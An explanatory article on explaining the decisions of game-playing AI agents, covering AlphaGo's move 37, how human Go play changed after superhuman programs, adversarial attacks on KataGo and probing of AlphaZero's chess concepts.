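# Explaining the decisions of game-playing AI agents to human observers: chess, Go and StarCraft

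## Why a sequence of decisions is harder to explain than a single prediction

Explainable reinforcement learning is research that aims to make the behaviour of trained software agents understandable to people. An agent is a program that observes a situation, acts, and then faces the situation its action helped to produce. Many of the best-known agents play games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and outplayed the strongest chess programs of the day. DeepMind's AlphaStar then beat professionals at StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which both sides build, scout and fight without taking turns and see only part of the map. None of these programs gives reasons for its decisions, so observers and opponents have to work them out themselves. Researchers have tried several ways to help.

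### How an agent picks an action

Such agents learn largely by reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and error to gain as much reward as possible over time. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the loop: the agent acts, the action changes the state of the environment, and a number, the reward, may follow. In a board game the reward typically comes once, at the end. An image classifier learns from photographs that already carry the right label. An agent in reinforcement learning, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, does not receive the correct action, and feedback may arrive long after the decision that mattered. (AlphaGo and AlphaStar did start from records of human games, so the contrast is not total.)

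In an example chess position, White is to move. Black has castled, and the black king is behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. A white pawn on e5 has driven away the knight that would normally guard h7. White's king's bishop is still on its starting square, and two developing moves look natural for it. It can go to d3, where it aims at h7, or make the quieter move to e2.

The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in a given state. Here it might give 0.45 to bishop d3, 0.40 to bishop e2, and spread the rest over the other legal moves. Value is the agent's estimate of how well things will go from a state. Formally, it is an expectation of the return $Z_t$, the sum of rewards from now until the end of the game, with a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay:

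$$Z_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}R(S_k,A_k),\qquad v^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}[Z_t\mid S_t=s],\qquad q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[Z_t\mid S_t=s,A_t=a]$$

The state value $v$ averages over whatever the policy $\pi$ would do next, while the action value $q$ fixes the first action and averages over everything after it. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for any other result, and $\gamma$ is 1, the expected return is the probability of winning, so a value of 0.62 means a 62 per cent chance.

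Chess agents usually also use search, which simulates future moves before the agent chooses one. For example, the program simulates moving a bishop to d3, followed by a plausible reply and a few more moves. It then estimates the value of the resulting position and uses that estimate to evaluate the bishop move. Search can lead the agent to reject the move its policy network initially preferred, so an explanation of the network alone may omit the step that determined the choice.

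In StarCraft, an agent must also act without seeing the whole map, because the "fog of war" hides everything except the ground near its own units. Suppose its scout glimpses one enemy flying unit and dies before seeing the rest of the base. The agent can build air defences, train more workers, or attack before a fleet appears. Its policy still assigns probabilities to actions and its value still estimates the chance of winning, but both depend on a guess about what the fog hides. The game offers more than 100 possible actions, according to *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and the consequences of an early decision typically appear only many frames later.

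### Where the comparison with image classifiers breaks down

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affected a decision, can miss the reasons for an agent's action. They accept that agents and image classifiers both use a network that takes in many features and produces one output, so researchers could carry the maps over from photographs to games. But they give the example of an agent on a grid that must pick up a coloured key, carry it to the lock of the same colour and open it. Some squares are ice, and stepping on ice carries a small chance of a large penalty. If a user asks why the agent moved right, a good answer might be something that a saliency map of the current grid doesn't show: that the agent picked up the blue key some steps ago, that the blue lock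 is far off in that direction, or that the agent prefers a quick route over ice to a slow safe one.

The argument from the past is open to question. In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such tasks, the current state contains everything the policy uses. The agent's choice depends on its holding the key now, however it got it. The argument from the past is stronger when the agent sees only part of the state, because the policy must then rely on a history of observations. The argument from the future applies in both cases, because training favoured actions whose rewards come later.

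*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) emphasizes instead that an agent reaches a state only because of what it did in the previous state. When a chess agent puts its bishop on the wrong square, it changes the positions it will face later, whereas a classifier that mislabels a photograph still gets the same next photograph.

An opponent makes a sequence of decisions even harder to explain, because the opponent can prevent the plan behind a move from being carried out. Suppose White plays bishop to d3. White may now threaten to sacrifice the bishop on h7, draw the king into the open and attack it with the knight and queen. If Black prevents this by pushing the h-pawn one square, a spectator looking through the finished game won't see the sacrifice that bishop to d3 was preparing. In StarCraft, a broadcast also usually shows the whole map, so a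 decision that looks foolish to the audience may have been sensible given the little that the player had scouted.

Then there is the sheer number of decisions. Nobody will sit through an explanation of every one, so somebody has to choose. HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir that Gajcin and Dusparic review, scores each state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

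Here $Q$ is the agent's estimate of an action's value. In the chess position, suppose the best move has a value of 0.62 and the worst, which gives away the queen, has a value of 0.05. The importance is then 0.57, which is high. But chess players can almost always find some way to give away a queen, so the score would flag many positions where no competent player faces a hard choice. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure is sensitive to the number of actions.

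### Two credit assignment problems

When an agent wins a game, it is hard to tell which of its hundreds of decisions earned the win. Marvin Minsky raised this problem in 1961. It is now called temporal credit assignment, which means working out how much an action at a particular time contributed to the outcome. Structural credit assignment means working out which part of the system deserves the credit. For a chess agent, that could be the policy, the value estimate, the search, or a group of connections inside one network. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) argues that an automatic explainer for StarCraft has to solve both problems before it can answer "why" questions, which even professional commentators seldom try to answer.

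Pignatelli and colleagues use a toy case to show that knowing which actions were optimal does not identify which ones affected the outcome. An agent starts at a fork where one branch leads to a reward of 1 whatever the agent does afterwards, and the other leads to nothing. Once the agent has taken the good branch, every later action has a value of 1 and so counts as optimal, though none of them makes any difference. Similarly, if one side in a chess game wins a queen early and can then win with any sensible moves, a list of optimal moves would include the whole second half of the game.

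Dodge and colleagues' requirement is perhaps too strong for explaining why an agent chose a move, which is a separate question from why it won. The choice depended on what the agent expected at the time, not on the later events that decided the game. White may play bishop to d3 to prepare an attack that Black then stops, and win forty moves later in an endgame. An explainer could correctly report what White expected from the move without having worked out what won the game.

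### Why 0.62 against 0.60 is not a reason

Suppose the agent plays bishop d3 because its final action value is 0.62, against 0.60 for bishop e2. These numbers rank the moves, which is enough for playing, but quite different facts about the position could produce the same values. For example, the value of bishop d3 might reflect a threat to h7 that one careless opponent in five misses and the other four parry.

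| Move | Win chance, careless Black (1 in 5) | Win chance, careful Black (4 in 5) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop d3, if it works as a trap | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Bishop d3, if it is simply a better square | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Bishop e2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Suppose the agent values bishop d3 at 0.62 and bishop e2 at 0.60. Bishop d3 may score higher because it sets a trap. If the opponent has a 20% chance of falling for it, the move's value is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.62. Against a careful opponent it is worth only 0.55, and bishop e2 would be the better move. But if bishop d3 scores higher because d3 is simply a better square, it is the right move against any opponent. A spectator who wants to copy the move needs to know which explanation is correct, and can't tell from the two values. The order of the moves could also be an accident of training if the agent's estimates are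 commonly off by 0.03.

Pignatelli and colleagues note that action values capture only a statistical correlation between actions and outcomes, which is the minimum that control requires. A measure of causal influence would be more reliable when circumstances change, but it is much harder to learn from experience. Reward decomposition recovers some of the information hidden in an agent's total value estimate by splitting it into named parts, such as damage dealt and damage taken.

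### Contrastive questions

The table compares two moves because people tend to ask for reasons with contrastive questions, which have the form "why this action and not that one?" The answer depends on the alternative named. An answer to "Why bishop d3 and not bishop e2?" should mention h7, while an answer to "Why bishop d3 and not a pawn advance on the other wing?" should mention getting pieces into play. Gajcin and Dusparic cite the philosopher Peter Lipton for the idea that a contrast narrows down the list of causes worth mentioning.

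Researchers answer such questions mainly by comparing the simulated outcomes of different behaviours or by using causal graphs of game variables. For the comparison, Jasper van der Waa and colleagues simulate the agent's behaviour and the user's alternative for a fixed number of steps, translate the results into terms such as "in a trap" or "near a forest", and report the outcomes that occurred only under the agent's behaviour.

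The other way is to change the current situation slightly, so that the agent would have picked the alternative. If Black's knight were back on f6, guarding h7, the agent might prefer bishop e2, and the viewer would learn that the missing knight mattered. But the changed situation doesn't always explain the decision. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reproduces an example from the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, where a method had to show when the agent would go left instead of right. The method generated a screen with Ms. Pac-Man missing. The network may well prefer "left" on that screen, but no player could learn anything from it.

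### One action, a stretch of play, or the whole policy

Explaining an agent's policy, rather than a single move, means covering situations that the viewer has never seen it face, so the explanation usually leaves out detail. One common approach trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. In a Mario game that Gajcin and Dusparic discuss, deeper trees earned more reward but had longer decision paths, which were harder to read, and the trees still did not match the original network.

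Saulières's survey of more than 250 papers groups methods by what they explain. It counts 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of play. Of the works on single actions, 54 point to features of the current state and 31 describe what the agent expects to happen next. Saulières suspects that the imbalance between the three groups comes from classifier research, which explains either a single decision or the whole model, with nothing in between. If he is right, the field has neglected the sequences of decisions that distinguish agents from classifiers.

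Some evidence suggests that viewers would welcome explanations that span several decisions. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (2021) reports a human evaluation using text-based games, in which most participants found the agent's goals easier to understand from one condensed explanation of a whole run than from a separate explanation for each step. But the quality of the explanations fell as the number of available actions rose, which is not encouraging for StarCraft, where an agent has very many actions to choose from.

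### Faithful explanations and rationalisations

A faithful explanation describes what caused the agent's choice. A rationalisation is a plausible reason, supplied afterwards, that may have played no part in the choice. The same sentence can be either. "Bishop d3 prepares an attack on the king" is faithful if the agent's preference for the move depended on that attack. It is a rationalisation if the preference came from something else and a person or a text generator supplied the usual reason.

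Some systems are designed to give the kind of reasons a person would give for an action. Saulières describes work by Upol Ehsan and colleagues, who collected people's explanations of particular actions in particular states and trained a model to produce similar ones. The model can produce fluent, sensible explanations, but they are based on what people thought, and nothing in the procedure as described ties them to the agent's computation.

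Faithfulness is easiest to test when the researcher has planted the cause of the agent's decisions. In an experiment recounted by Gajcin and Dusparic, Sam Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent on Atari game screens with added pixels that encoded the move an expert would most likely make. The agent played well, and an observer would naturally have assumed that it was following the game, but saliency maps showed that it was using the added pixels. Nobody planted the causes of a chess network's moves, so researchers have no known cause to check an explanation against, and the evidence for faithfulness is less direct.

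Dodge and colleagues point to earlier work on a trade-off between faithfulness and interpretability, in which a more faithful explanation is likely to be harder to understand. A complete record of a search, with every position and estimate, would be perfectly faithful but useless to a spectator.

### How researchers judge an explanation

Much of the research on viewers starts from the mental model, an observer's picture of how the agent works, which lets them predict what it will do. Penney, Dodge and colleagues, in *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI*, treat improving that model as the whole purpose of explanation, at least to the point where a person can judge whether an agent is good enough for the job. The most direct way to test the model is task prediction, in which people see a situation and guess the agent's next action. Other studies measure people's satisfaction,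 their trust in the agent, how many of its faults they find, or whether their own play improves.

These measures can give different results. Penney and colleagues cite two studies that did not involve games. In one, on automation, self-reported satisfaction stayed steady even when the system's accuracy was very low. In the other, justifying why an algorithm worked increased people's blind faith in it but did not improve their considered trust. Kim and colleagues invited 20 experienced players to assess StarCraft programs, and the players' ranking differed from the ranking based on competition results because they gave more weight to things like decision-making skill.

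The chess position shows how an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a viewer is told that bishop to d3 prepares an attack, when the agent in fact preferred d3 as a better square for the endgame. The viewer is satisfied with the explanation but wrongly predicts that the queen will head for the king next. Their own chess may still improve, since attacking h7 is a sound plan for a human player. Task prediction is also an imperfect measure, because people can learn an agent's habits without understanding them, and even someone who understands the agent perfectly may guess wrong when two moves score 0.62 and 0.60.

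Most methods have no evidence from users on any of these measures. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places clearly within the field, 55 include a user study.

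## AlphaGo's move 37 and what Go players could learn from it

On 10 March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo played the second of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world championships. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones don't move once placed, but a player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. AlphaGo played Black, and at move 37 it placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth line.

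Players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge but gives the opponent the territory underneath. That territory is small when the opponent's stone is on the third line and larger when it is on the fourth. The web page *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol* explains that, by the usual teaching, a stone on the fifth line gives away too much territory.

Professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake, according to Envisioning's *Move 37*. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a Go forum user called mumps passed on reports that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at a move, apparently this one. The user suggested that they might have to think again. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost five games to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its developers, was also puzzled, but said that after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked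 with the others on the board. According to Gigaom's *AI Minute*, Lee studied the move for a while and later called it "creative and beautiful".

Gigaom also claims that move 37 lost the game for Lee, but a later analysis places the turning point at move 50. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) ran the game through KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. It put Black's chance of winning at about 40 per cent at the start and raised it most sharply at move 50. Lee played the even-numbered moves, so if the count starts at one, the jump points to a mistake by him. mumps wrote that, at the time, neither Lee nor the commentators had found any real error in his play.

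### What AlphaGo computed

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. DeepMind trained the policy network on games between strong human players, so its probabilities estimated how likely such a player was to make each move. The value network learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself.

The search was a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At every position $s$ on the way, it takes the move $a$ with the highest score:

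$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average result of the simulations that have already gone through the move, $P$ is the policy network's probability, $N$ is the number of visits (how many simulations have tried the move), and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates as likely or that the search has rarely tried. When the walk leaves the known tree, the program adds the new position and evaluates it. The 2016 version mixed the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end. The program then uses the evaluation to update $Q$ and $N$ for every move on the path. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

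The search can still choose a move to which the policy network gives a very low probability, but only after many simulations. Suppose a familiar move has a probability of 0.40, an average result of 0.50, and all the visits so far. An untried move starts with an assumed result of 0.45, and $c$ is 1. If the untried move has a probability of 0.01, the search first tries it after about 90 simulations. If its probability is 0.0001, the search first tries it after about 258,000. After that, the move needs good results to get more visits.

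DeepMind's staff could read figures like these during the match. After game 1, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, said that Lee had pushed the program to its limits. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* notes that he was judging from statistics in Google's technical room. The American Go E-Journal reported that after game 2, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said AlphaGo had been confident of winning from the midway point, while professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. The program could supply a win estimate, visit counts and the line of play it considered most likely. These outputs are faithful because they come from the computation that picked the move, but they don't include the kind of reason a Go player would accept, such as Fan Hui's remark about stones working together. His remark may be right about the position without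 explaining why the search chose the move.

### One in ten thousand

The best-known number about move 37 is one in ten thousand, the estimated probability that a human would play it. Two secondary accounts, Envisioning and Gigaom, report this figure, and Envisioning attributes it to the policy network, which had learned to imitate human players. People sometimes mistake it for the probability that AlphaGo gave its own move.

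So the figure measures how surprising the move was, but doesn't explain why AlphaGo chose it. If anything, the low probability counted against the move, since a low $P$ shrinks the bonus in the formula above. At move 37 there were roughly 325 empty points on the board, and a strong player would seriously consider only a handful of them, so the network must have given similarly low probabilities to many terrible moves. Move 37 differed from those in how AlphaGo evaluated the positions that followed it, which the one-in-ten-thousand figure doesn't include. The figure is also hard to verify, because a network's estimates for very rare events rest on few examples.

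### What players received afterwards

Go players could also study AlphaGo's later games. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, a newer version playing online as Master won 60 games in a row against professionals. In May 2017 DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. That December DeepMind released a teaching tool with win rates for about 6,000 openings drawn from 230,000 human games. Users could step through an opening and compare AlphaGo's win rate for each continuation with those for the moves people usually played.

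DeepMind also explained some of AlphaGo's ideas in words, including its early invasion at the 3-3 point, the intersection of the third lines in a corner. Players had long considered the textbook version bad in the opening, because it secures the corner but lets the opponent build a strong wall facing the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the textbook exchanges. This made the corner slightly less secure, but the opponent's wall was weaker, and the invader could still escape or finish the sequence later. This is a good contrastive explanation because it names the rejected alternative and what was wrong with it. People wrote it after studying the games, and AlphaGo supplied only the moves and their evaluations.

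Open-source programs then let players run similar analysis on their own computers. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo all learned by playing themselves, as AlphaGo's successors did, and analysis software built on them lists candidate moves with win rates, visit counts and likely continuations. KataGo also predicts who will own each point of the board at the end of the game, which players can view as a coloured map. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo's developer added the ownership output to speed up training, and that the program does not use it to choose moves. The map comes from the same network as the win rate and is probably related to what the program evaluates, but a player who treats it as the explanation for a win rate or a move is guessing.

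### How human play changed

Go players soon began to imitate AlphaGo. In May 2017 Ke Jie, playing against AlphaGo, invaded at the 3-3 point on the seventh move. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) reports that viewers in the commentary room gasped because AlphaGo was the only player known to risk it so early. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that authors have since written books on the new theory.

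The largest study of whether players also got better is *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, by Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023). They used KataGo to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves played by professionals from 1950 to 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. They scored each move as 100 minus the gap, in percentage points, between its win rate and that of KataGo's preferred move, so a move with a 49 per cent win rate scores 97 if KataGo's choice has 52 per cent. They also rated a game as more novel the sooner it reached a sequence of moves never seen in earlier games.

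The quality of players' moves had been nearly flat for 66 years but rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, and players began leaving known sequences earlier. In a regression that allowed for differences between players and between stages of the game, ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves, which depart from known sequences, improved by 1.11. Novel moves had scored an average of 0.61 points below other moves before the strong programs appeared, but only 0.09 below afterwards. Half a point is small for a single move, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so such gains can add up.

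Shin and colleagues then tested whether players had just memorised the programs' moves. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the improvement remained when they removed these. The quality of moves played after move 20 also rose, although 99 per cent of games have reached a new sequence by then. So did the quality of replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. The rise in novelty barely changed when they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, as if those moves had been played before the human ones.

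These tests are strong evidence against players reciting whole sequences, but weaker evidence against more local imitation. A player can memorize a corner sequence and use it in a new whole-board position, and a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second, which the analysis software also displays. KataGo also computes the index used to score players, so a player who adopts its preferences scores better. Most of those preferences are probably sound, since KataGo is far stronger than any human, but the index can't distinguish a player who knows why a move is good from one who has seen it recommended.

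The study also does not establish that novelty caused the improvement, which it lists as an open question. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researcher Lanctot goes further and credits the improvement to the programs' creative moves. Silver, quoted by Scientific American, was impressed by how fast players had absorbed the discoveries. According to that article, players gained access to data on the programs' moves in 2017. That timing fits improvement from studying with the programs better than improvement from the shock of the match alone.

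Over a longer period, the change in openings looks smaller. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied more than four centuries of professional records, over 118,000 games according to the preprint. The review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) describes the disruption from superhuman programs as modest and short-lived compared with those four centuries of play. Opening diversity peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining before AlphaGo, as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. This is consistent with the rise in move quality, because players can converge on a few openings and play them well.

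Cerioli and colleagues looked past the opening, at how many fights stay unresolved at once. They treat groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. To link them, they place a stone at random, see how KataGo's ownership predictions change, and repeat. Two groups whose predicted fates shift together get a strong link, weakened by distance. The largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix, $\lambda_1$, is their measure of "tension". It is high when one move can affect many groups. They sum its average over the first 200 moves:

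$$\mathcal{T}=\sum_{k=1}^{200}\bar{\lambda}_1(k)$$

Tension in professional games was level from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. The data run to 2026, with about 150 games for each four-year period. Cerioli and colleagues think professionals learned from programs to leave more of the board unsettled. General improvement is an unlikely explanation, because among modern players of different ranks tension falls as skill rises (beginners create a lot of it through crowded local fights). Simple copying of the programs' habits doesn't fit well either, because recent professionals play slightly closer to the previous move than earlier ones did, whereas programs in computer tournaments tend to play farther away.

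The early start is a problem for their interpretation. They connect it with Crazy Stone, a program that used Monte Carlo tree search from about 2006. But programs of that period were much weaker than professionals, and it is hard to see what a champion would have learned from them. The peak after AlphaGo is better evidence of influence. They also found that human error rates climb steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate. Professionals may have adopted a style they can't yet handle as well as the programs do.

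All of this evidence comes from game records, which show what players did but not whether they understood why it worked. Researchers could test understanding by asking players to predict a program's move in an unfamiliar position, or to say when a recommended move would stop working.

### Go terms inside the networks

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, studied whether Go-playing networks contain anything like the concepts that players use. They collected about 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games. Of these, 9,524 used the full-size board and had 458,182 comments in total. They recorded which of 30 common Go terms appeared in each comment, and did the same for 60 ordinary words as a control.

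They fed the positions into two policy networks, ELF OpenGo and a network trained to imitate human moves, which played at the level of a good amateur. At each layer they trained a concept probe, here a logistic regression, to predict from that layer's activity whether the comment on a position used a given term. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a position whose comment has the term gets a higher score than one whose comment lacks it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

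| Term in the comment | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Alive | safe from capture | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | quality of a group's arrangement | 0.62 | 0.64 |

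Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules to detect four patterns directly on the board: cuts, eyes, ladders and walls. Probes detected these patterns with average AUCs of 0.96 and 0.98, mostly from early layers. The terms from comments had average AUCs of 0.68 and 0.70 and were predicted best from later layers. The researchers take this to mean that the later layers hold abstractions similar to those in human commentary.

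The scores are low partly because of what reviewers choose to mention. A reviewer seldom mentions an atari that both players can see, and may discuss a ko that never happened. Similarly, the score for "alive" concerns whether a reviewer would use the word, and is little evidence of whether the network can judge which groups will survive. Even a high score shows only that information is available in the network, not whether the network uses it to pick a move, and Tomlin and colleagues make no causal claim.

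### The ring that KataGo misjudged

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo could be badly wrong on that point. They trained an opposing program, or adversary, by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to the weights. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early and lose on a technicality of the scoring rules. After they blocked this, a second adversary learned to win by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding and capturing the ring.

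This adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, more than enough for superhuman play. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo made ten million visits per move. The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. For most of a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the ring was captured, so a student following it would have had no warning.

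Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90 per cent of games. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones. In ordinary play, KataGo has the advantage. Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that Shin Jinseo, the top human player, played KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour, lost the first game and won the next two.

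Observers had good reason to think that KataGo could recognize when a group was in danger. It had captured and saved groups correctly in a huge number of games, and "it sees that the group is alive" predicted its moves well. Players apply the same rule to a ring as to any other shape, so they expected the program to do the same. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had instead learned a local method for judging groups, which fails on large rings. Wang and colleagues found a few channels in one layer that responded very differently when a single stone broke the ring. This locates part of the fault but does not yet explain it.

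KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. For the second defence, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

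| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (network of December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (network of May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
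| Same | Long ring, many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks take more computation, and the long-ring attack won only 4 per cent of games once the defender had 4,096 visits. Stopping a known attack is fairly easy: the original adversary no longer wins against the retrained KataGo. But every defence lost to some newly trained attack. The transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional design was not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect training by self-play, in which a program only meets an opponent with the same blind spot. The variants of the ring look only slightly different to a human and are about equally easy to defend against, yet networks trained on the older variants still lost to the newer ones.

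## AlphaZero's chess concepts and the attempt to teach them to grandmasters

The ring attack showed that KataGo does not judge a ring of stones by the rule human players use, as Go players had assumed it did. To find out whether a network has a human concept, researchers need to look inside it as well as at its moves. AlphaZero is a good subject because it learned entirely from self-play, so if its network contains something like king safety, that concept did not come from imitating people.

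McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the chess network for such concepts. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author.

AlphaZero has one network that outputs both a policy and a value, whereas AlphaGo had a separate network for each. During training, AlphaZero's search runs 800 simulations per move. Training then adjusts the network to predict which moves the search ranked highest and who won, so the policy comes to approximate the search's results. McGrath and colleagues trained a network this way for a million steps and saved a copy every thousand steps. They studied the network without the search, so their results cover its immediate evaluation of a position but not the calculation of variations.

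### How to train and check a probe

The main part of the network is a stack of 20 layers. Each layer turns the position into 16,384 numbers, called activations, with 256 for each of the 64 squares. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that computes a number from a chess position. "Has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, while "mobility" gives a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. They took many of these functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation code contains its programmers' ideas of what matters in a position. They wrote another 116 for features such as forks, pins and pawn structure.

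A concept probe then tries to compute the concept from the activations alone. If $z_n^l$ stands for the activations of layer $l$ in position $n$, and $c_n$ for the true value of the concept there, the probe is a weighted sum $w^{\top}z_n^l+b$ with weights chosen to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w^{\top}z_n^l+b-c_n\right)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert w\rVert_1+|b|\right)$$

The first term is the average squared error. The second penalizes every non-zero weight, which forces the probe to rely on only a few activations. Without this penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights might compute the concept itself, and its success would be weak evidence about the network. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe is a logistic regression, as in the study of Go terms.

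McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games, trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions, and tested it on others. They scored the probes by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts they used a similar scale, with 0 for random guessing. They repeated this for every concept at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

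A good probe score could still be an artefact, so the researchers ran several checks. Probes trained on the raw board showed how much of a concept was readable before the network processed the position. Probes trained on a network with random weights showed how much of the score came merely from representing the position with more numbers. Probes trained to predict random values scored zero, as they should. A second training run gave much the same results as the first.

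The comparison with the raw board matters because no layer can add information about a position. The placement of the pieces already determines whether a king is in danger. A rising score means that the network has converted this information into a form that a simple model can use.

### Which concepts appeared, and when

For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, they typically rose through the early layers and levelled off after the tenth. McGrath and colleagues infer in the journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), that the later layers either select moves or compute features missing from the researchers' list of concepts.

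Once training had reached 64,000 steps, probes could predict even Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position fairly well, with an $r^2$ above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. They could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. This suggests that the network takes account of at least one possible reply without the search. Later work on look-ahead inside a chess network extends this finding.

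In well-trained networks, Stockfish's scores for threats and for material imbalance were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder in later ones. The network may use these quantities to compute something else and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum. Other concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, could barely be read in any layer. Most of the concepts the probes failed to read involved pawns. This may be a fault of the probes, since a position usually has many pawns and the penalty on weights makes it harder for a probe to track them all.

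McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe overestimated White's position, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation code does not need to account for this, because its search automatically follows a sequence of captures to the end. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through such a sequence, so its network has to account for the coming capture.

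They then tried to predict the network's value output from the concepts. Material was the first concept to contribute to the prediction, at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility contributed from 32,000. When they used only the difference between the two players' counts of each piece, the weights settled after 128,000 steps close to the values that beginners learn, such as about five pawns for a rook.

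Kramnik came to a similar order by reading games. His colleagues played saved copies of the network against each other and gave him 100 random games from each pairing. He judged that the copy from 16,000 training steps evaluated material only crudely and lost pieces in complicated exchanges. He thought the 64,000-step copy beat the 32,000-step copy mainly because it evaluated king safety better, while the 32,000-step copy overrated its own attacks and underrated its opponent's. By 128,000 steps, he found, the network could accept a sacrificed piece, survive the attack and win with the extra material. Kramnik wrote this before seeing the other results, so the agreement gives them some support. His assessment also connects the concepts to how the network plays, which the probes alone do not.

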